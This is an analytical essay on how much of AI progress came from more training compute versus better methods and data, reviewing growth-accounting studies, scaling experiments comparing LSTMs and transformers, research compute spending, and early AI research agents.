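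Results from 2026 support both sides. The 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data has lagged behind METR's trend. But Astra scored at least 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at all six settings once it could keep its reasoning. Six months earlier, the best models had scored near zero. Marcus's argument gives little reason to expect such high reliability in unfamiliar environments. However, these environments were simple and perfectly consistent, unlike most offices.

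### Back to research, with big computers

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the broader problem is that models generalise much worse than people do, so they can excel on a test and then make elementary mistakes on a slightly different task. The Witness results for Claude Opus 5 look like an example. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and Transformer quotes him as concluding that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks the existing recipe has become so expensive that another large increase in size is no longer the obvious next step, though he doesn't claim that scaling has stopped working.

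Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, goes further in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and points to small recent models that outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected support the same view. But when a small new model beats a large old one, that shows methods have improved, not how well a large new model would perform. Among Llama or Qwen models of the same generation, which were trained in much the same way, the larger ones still had longer time horizons.

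Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that he expects someone to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the networks previously used for text. Marcus calls this a concession that scaling has failed, but it reads at least as naturally as a bet that there is more to gain, particularly since Altman expects AI systems to help with the search. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat scaling and a change of paradigm as separate routes that developers can follow at the same time.

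Transformer's article is sympathetic to the alternatives but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. It also raises the possibility that language models will reach general intelligence before any of the rival approaches is ready. Those approaches are expensive too, because learning from video or from constant practice in simulated worlds takes a great deal of computation. The researchers leaving the large companies to pursue them have had to raise very large sums.

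## How much past progress came from compute, and how much from better methods?

The success of small new models against much larger old ones doesn't show how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from growing budgets. To estimate each share, researchers use growth accounting, a method from economics that splits growth in output into the part due to extra labour and capital and the part due to everything else. They estimate how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, subtract that from the total gain, and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

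The simplest version assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

C is training compute, k is the slope of the line, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If capability rises by more than compute can explain, b must have gone up. Dividing the rise in b by k and taking the exponential gives the factor by which compute would have had to grow to have the same effect. People usually quote this number as the rate of algorithmic progress.

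Recently, the best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year while compute has grown about fivefold. If the slope of capability against the natural log of compute is 0.168, compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units, of a year's gain. The remaining 0.28 units are equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.28/0.168), or about 5.3, so compute and methods contributed about equally. If the slope is 0.12, the improvement in methods is equivalent to about a 20-fold increase in compute. A flatter slope attributes less of the gain to compute and makes each remaining unit equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

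This procedure estimates algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. That remainder includes the effects of better training data, errors in the compute figures and practice on the tests, as well as new algorithms.

### Halving every eight months

The usual baseline is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, recording each model's size, its amount of training text and its loss on a standard collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They then changed the Chinchilla formula so that both penalties shrink over time as well as with scale:

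L = (A/N^α) × e^(−r × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−s × t)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The rates r and s describe how quickly methods improve at using parameters and tokens, respectively. The formula leaves out E, the loss that scaling cannot remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably. This formula, chosen from about 90 variants, predicted the loss of held-out models well, with an R² of about 0.91.

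Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, falling to roughly a third each year. The estimate is highly uncertain. Their preprint gave a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, but the published version gave a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months. Under the published interval, the compute needed could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from about 1.5 to 64 each year.

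At the central rate, better methods had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over those years and accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because no two models in the data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold.

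Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between particular pairs of models. Each factor's contribution depends on which is counted first. Suppose more compute alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 50, better methods alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 40. Compute contributes 50 points if it is counted first and 40 if second, while methods contribute 20 or 10. A Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory, averages over the possible orders. In this example, it attributes 45 points (75 per cent of the fall) to compute and 15 points (25 per cent) to methods.

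By this measure, larger models and more data produced 60 to 95 per cent of the gains. Their share was 59 per cent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, and 93 per cent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Methods kept improving at about the same pace in the later years, but spending on compute rose much faster.

The main difficulty is separating the effects of better methods and more compute, which arrived together. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will attribute to compute some of the gains from their methods. Anson Ho, the first author, discusses this objection in a February 2026 guide for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He credits it to Parker Whitfill, who argued that the bias could go either way and that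 the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially devastating for his own estimate.

Measuring performance by loss also excludes everything that developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their time horizons rose ninetyfold, so accounting based on loss would have shown almost no progress from either compute or methods in those three years.

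### From text prediction to benchmarks

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses benchmark scores instead. Models master individual benchmarks within a year or two, so the study puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The study can then compare two models that never took the same test by using overlapping results from other models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

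The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). To find the slope k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta.

| Family used to find the slope | Slope k | Improvement in methods per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10× |
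| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50× |

The average slope implies a gain of about sixfold a year. The researchers distrust Llama 3.1's flat slope but could not find a good reason to exclude the model. Meta trains its small models on far more text than they can use efficiently, but this doesn't explain the flat slope, because correcting for it would spread the models over a wider range of useful compute and make the slope even flatter.

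The sixfold rate is based on the models that were most capable when released. Some of them reached that level by using a lot of compute with ordinary methods. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods at each date, the rate was about ninefold, with estimates from 3 to 40.

### Catching up with a fixed target

The fastest estimates come from measuring how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Researchers pick a level, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draw a line through those models. Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate of this kind by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The median across several levels of capability was a 16-fold fall a year, while a weighted average of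 the same results was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Conclusions about the importance of scale depend on how fast compute grows and how fast methods improve. Effective compute grows by the product of these two factors, so each one's share of the growth has to be measured in logarithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, compute's share is ln(5) / (ln(5) + ln(3)), or about 59%.

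| What the rate describes | Improvement in methods per year | Share of compute in growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 59% |
| Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 47% |
| Catching up, median | 16× | 37% |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60× | 28% |

The figures in the table support widely different answers. The published interval around the first row alone, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, would put compute's share anywhere from 81 down to 28 per cent. But the two catch-up rates do not belong in an account of how the most capable models improved.

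One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction in the compute needed to catch up, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Distillation also does not help a developer surpass every existing model.

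Catch-up rates also overstate progress when the first developer to reach a given level of performance wasted compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a fall of about 244 million times (5¹²) over a year, and methods clearly did not improve that much. Either xAI had used more compute than it needed, or OpenAI already had better methods, or both. Errors in the compute estimates also inflate the rate, because the trend line is always drawn through the models that appear to have used the least compute.

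The growth of capability provides a rough check on these rates. If methods at the frontier had improved 60-fold a year while compute grew fivefold, effective compute would have grown 300-fold a year. With the average slope of 0.168, the best models would then have gained 0.96 units a year, far more than the actual 0.55. Even a 16-fold improvement in methods would imply a gain of 0.74. With the flatter slope of Llama 3.1, a 16-fold improvement would fit the actual gain, and a 60-fold improvement would be slightly too fast. So a rate in the tens isn't impossible at the frontier, but it requires compute to be much less useful than most of the evidence indicates.

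Ho's best guess in the guide for Epoch AI is that better methods increase effective compute tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The guess includes an allowance for training after pretraining, which none of the estimates fully captures. At tenfold, compute would account for 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Its share would be 70 per cent at twofold and 29 per cent at fiftyfold.

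### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for the importance of scale. It uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to examine whether leading companies owe their position to compute or to private techniques. It measures capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, adjusted for guessing.

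Their regression has four parts:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The models are divided into three release periods, and those in the same period have the same period term, which represents progress across the whole field. Models from the same company have the same developer term, which represents its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

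The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. This would raise a model's score from 50 per cent, which is odds of 1, to 69 per cent. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a compute multiplier. The period term for the most recent models is 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate from text prediction.

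Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to examine why some models score higher than others. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Among the ten major developers alone, compute explained 45 per cent.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, at 30.2 per cent, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, at 84.6 per cent. Compute explained 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's, which is where the paper's headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from. These are shares of a model's whole score, counted up from a very small model, so they depend on where the count begins. (The published coefficients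 reproduce both shares if one starts at about 10¹⁸ operations.)

The breakdown of the improvement is easier to interpret. Between the two models, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5.

| Component | Best model, Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to score 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
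| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models did. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, a far larger factor than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

The last column shows the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent. Within 26 months, the compute required fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold counting minor developers, so the rates were at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year. These rates match the range of the catch-up estimates, but they come from the same data in which shared progress ran at about 3.5-fold a year. This is good evidence that catching up and advancing the frontier proceed at different speeds.

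Developers also differ widely. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after controlling for release date. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Part of this spread reflects specialisation, since a company may tune one model for mathematics and another for conversation. The spread still suggests that a given amount of compute doesn't guarantee a particular result.

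### How far the regression can be trusted

MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions, so it measures knowledge and reasoning. A model that scores 85 per cent on it may be unable to keep track of a two-hour programming job. The nearest agentic equivalent is Whitfill and colleagues' work on time horizons, which double about 1.7 times a year. Growth in training compute accounts for about one of those doublings, or nearly 60 per cent, well below the share Mertens and colleagues found for exam questions.

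The regression also leaves out the ten reasoning models in the data, including o1. Excluding them was reasonable because the researchers calculate compute as 6 × N × D, which omits most reinforcement learning and all the computation a model does while answering. But reasoning was the main alternative to scale at the frontier in those years. Without the reasoning models, the best model left was GPT-4.5, which had unusually heavy pretraining. Mertens and colleagues report that adding the ten models back makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

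OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the paper uses an uncertain figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations from an outside website, LifeArchitect.ai. That would be 40 times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the improvement.

To guard against such errors, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from that website. DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model of the last period, and compute accounts for 1.5 of the total rise of about 1.8 in log-odds. Only the compute figure is usable, because the other components printed for this comparison do not add up to the total. The repeated analysis seems to confirm the main result, but it relies on a compute figure of 10^25.8 operations for DeepSeek V3, which is almost certainly too high.

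DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The paper's compute figure matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion. Counting only the 37 billion, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four times as many as Llama 2. At the paper's slope, compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter of the improvement. This is only a rough estimate, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. Overcounting parameters may also be why DeepSeek, which is known for economical training, ranks as the least efficient of the major developers.

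The number of models overstates the evidence, because most are modified versions of a much smaller number of base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually had to assign them the compute of the base. The estimate of shared progress also looks fragile. The period terms for the second and third spans are almost identical, at 0.70 and 0.69, which would mean that the field made all its progress before the middle of 2024 and none in the following nine months. More likely, the method can't measure progress over such short periods.

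The paper therefore gives good support for the limited claim that progress from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 came mostly from scale. DeepSeek V3, which scored 73 per cent with perhaps a thousandth of the compute attributed to GPT-4.5, probably depended much more on methods. The paper's data end in March 2025, so they don't show whether later agents improved mainly through scale or through methods.

### Better algorithms or better data?

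We could measure exactly how much progress compute doesn't explain and still not know what produced it. Ho points out in the Epoch AI guide that GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. But both are transformers, and the design changes between them don't look large enough to explain that gain.

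Part of the explanation may be that some methods bring larger gains as compute grows, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, so scaling up an old idea is counted as new progress. The other main candidate is data. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers trained early language models on web pages with little filtering, but now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. One of Millidge's examples is Microsoft's Phi series of small models, which learned largely from synthetic textbook-style text.

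The results of Mertens and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Microsoft and Nvidia were the most efficient major developers. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's output. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models of this kind as secret sauce, so a high developer term does not necessarily mean a better algorithm.

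In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who warns that he has never trained a language model, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer amount to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes a two- or threefold improvement to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold to a group of five smaller changes, and perhaps another twofold to tricks that earlier studies overlooked. He counts longer context windows, better use of hardware, better data and new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, separately.

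As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. He suggests that this combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and 8-fold from data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, which means the cost halved about every 13 months. Data account for 45 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and nobody has measured them separately. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards, so the example is weak evidence about gains that appear only in large models.

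The same gain can also be counted as either better methods or more compute. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity, buys more chips, and finds that communication delays between them reduce the figure to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. Byrnes suspects that companies count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, although from outside it looks as if the company only bought more chips. Anyone who multiplies the company's algorithmic gains by its growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes offers this as one possible explanation for the guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that methods improve about fourfold a year.

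There are several objections to giving data most of the credit. Better data helps most on benchmarks that resemble it, and Byrnes himself doubts that it helps much in predicting a fixed set of Wikipedia articles, yet the estimate based on such texts also shows fast progress. Ho and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from getting more out of each token rather than each parameter, which is what better tokens would produce. But their method cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text, and Ho has since noted that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

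Ho also objects in the Epoch AI guide that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. He concludes that data quality and the growing advantage of some methods at scale both matter, but he isn't convinced that together they account for the measured rates. Capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 with little growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

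The two categories also overlap. A program that generates mathematics problems and checks the answers is an algorithm, but it produces data. A simulated office in which an agent can practise is worth little without a working method of reinforcement learning, and vice versa, so any division of credit between them is arbitrary. For text, at least, researchers could test the split directly by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data, with the same compute, and comparing both with the original pairings. The test would be expensive because it would have to be done at large scale to settle much about current models.

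Better data complicates Chan and colleagues' contrast between scaling and "fundamental algorithmic insights" because it doesn't clearly belong to either. Improving data differs from simply adding more, but it often takes money and labour rather than a new idea. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. To the extent that such spending produced the progress not explained by compute, counting all of that progress as insight understates how much of past progress a large budget could buy.

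## What does it take to find a better method?

A large budget buys some of the progress that growth accounting attributes to better methods, for example through spending on data. Large budgets would matter even more if some new methods helped only in large training runs. A developer would then have to scale up to benefit from such a method, and perhaps to discover it, so scale and insight would not be separate routes to progress.

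In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT took the estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that figure from the inventions of the period.

### Many small improvements

They began with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

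| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Transforms signals between layers | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05× |

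The gains also overlap, so measuring inventions separately and multiplying the results overestimates what they achieved together. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of these components (all but the optimizer) predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but replacing all four at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing else fits it.

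Moving from the older LSTM network to the full modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this size. Generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The ablations all used one small model, so they could not show whether a gain changes with scale. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each type reached at each level of compute. For a transformer with 2017-style components and for an LSTM, the curves are:

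transformer loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The small difference between the exponents has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

| Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
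|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4× |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

Each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about ten. A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹³ operations would see no more gain than from a new position encoding, and might reasonably drop the idea. At 10²² operations, the same idea yields a larger gain than all the small improvements combined. The later changes to the transformer hardly altered the exponent, so the gain from them stays roughly constant with scale.

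The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between parameters and data, where Hoffmann's advice replaced Kaplan's. Kaplan's advice was nearly right for small models but got worse as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They attribute 352-fold to the transformer and 3.7-fold to the new division of compute, which together make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

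The 3.7 is based on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and the corrected ones lower it to about 2.4. The 88 per cent would barely change, because the method subtracts this gain from the transformer's measured advantage, so the transformer's share would grow as this one shrank.

The size of the total is much less certain than the pattern. The experiments stop at roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves about 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A better-tuned LSTM might also scale better, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes in data, which may explain much of the rest.

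If they are broadly right, a rate of algorithmic progress means little without the baseline it is measured against. Suppose developers keep training the same design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. The yearly growth comes from larger compute budgets, which widen the existing design's advantage over the LSTM, rather than from any new invention.

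This favours large developers, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. At 10¹⁶ operations, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. A small group that adopted every new idea would have received only a small part of the benefit.

Smaller groups can also recognise such a method. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors that were already several generations old, and that was enough to detect the difference in slope. A university can do the same by training models of several sizes and comparing the curves, instead of comparing two models at one size. It cannot cheaply show that the curve continues for another five orders of magnitude, which a developer would want to know before spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

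### Did scaling decide which methods people found?

The history of the transformer could mean that good methods need scale, or that developers who are scaling look for methods that suit scaling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the second possibility in an appendix.

The usual model equates capability, now written C, with effective compute, A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they consider

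C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. If T is 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until compute increases. So even brilliant researchers with a fixed amount of compute would soon stop making progress.

But a further question in the appendix is why the world doesn't already have a stock of excellent methods that only need larger computers. Probably nobody has a reason to look for such methods, or a way to check them, before those computers exist. Developers found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute were limited for the long term, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, because what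 is cheap or scarce affects the direction of invention.

The reply is plausible, and the falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives it some support, since people have kept finding cheaper ways to reach that small, fixed target. However, demand for efficient small-scale methods doesn't guarantee that large gains exist. Thousands of academics have worked with small budgets since 2012, yet Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues also say the MIT experiments "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, which is too strong for a result that depends so heavily on extrapolation.

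### How much compute research uses

Large developers also use compute to find methods. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 from figures that journalists had obtained. OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so that actual spending on research compute was $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives about $5 billion for research and development.

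Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final training run to see how much of this spending produced released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 processors running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the total.

Two Chinese companies later disclosed comparable figures when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The Chinese companies' budgets were far smaller, at $141 million and $216 million, so the pattern doesn't depend on having billions to spend.

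These estimates measure spending, and they overstate the experiments' share of computing operations because processors sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run. The 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending that was not spent on final runs also includes generating synthetic data and training models that it never released. The OpenAI figures came from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Even so, final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to make up half the total.

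So an insight at a leading laboratory typically comes with heavy spending on compute, and that spending is growing. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's research and development compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion. It also reports a commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple the total 2025 budget.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

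High spending on experiments doesn't prove that progress requires them. If compute is cheap and staff are expensive, a laboratory might run many careless experiments where a poorer one would think harder and run a few good ones. Economists describe this choice with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress. At σ = 0, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportion.

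Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. The basic equation is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Research compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff (σ) is 2.58, so the two look highly substitutable.

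In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of operations. A method for a large model may need a test on a large model, so the same compute allows fewer useful experiments as frontier models grow. They therefore divided a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate of σ became −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means experiments and researchers are close to perfect complements.

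The same behaviour can produce both answers for σ. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and a company buys four times as much compute per researcher. The ratio of compute to staff rises fourfold when the relative price changes twofold, so σ = ln(4)/ln(2) = 2. But suppose the company's main model also becomes four times as large. A full-scale experiment now uses four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ = 0.

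Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This constant ratio does little harm in the first specification. In the second, it keeps the number of experiments per company constant, which is the quantity that specification is supposed to study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second specification, so the R² of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks.

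The first result is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different way of calculating the price of compute, it falls to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but the conclusion about bottlenecks depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

Knowing how well small experiments predict large ones would make it easier to choose between the specifications. If a test at a thousandth of full scale gives the right answer, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as constant. The experiments with LSTMs suggest that it varies by method, since a small test is enough to assess a new activation function but badly underestimates the benefit of a new architecture. That makes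 the second specification more believable for the inventions that mattered most, although it doesn't make the estimate itself reliable.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the matter by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

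### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could change the price of research labour much more than hiring could, and they may also be able to run the experiments. In the simplest setup, an agent edits the program that trains a small model, runs it, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats this for hours. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) traces this setup to Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch.

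Progress in such loops typically consists of long flat stretches and rare jumps, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which collected records from 13 public sources of agent runs. More time helps somewhat. The research agent in *Pro2 Agent* (2026) reached medal level in 70.7 per cent of the machine-learning competitions in a benchmark with 24 hours for each, and in 76.0 per cent with 48. But these competitions test how well an agent applies known methods, so success at them is weak evidence that it could invent a new kind of network.

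Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that compared agents with people on a task closer to real research. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Based on interviews with contributors, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements for less than that, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. The agent's results come from a single run, and easy improvements may have been unusually scarce because experts had already worked on NanoGPT a lot.

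The companies report much larger effects on their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures. Anthropic's engineers estimated in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the lines of code each engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

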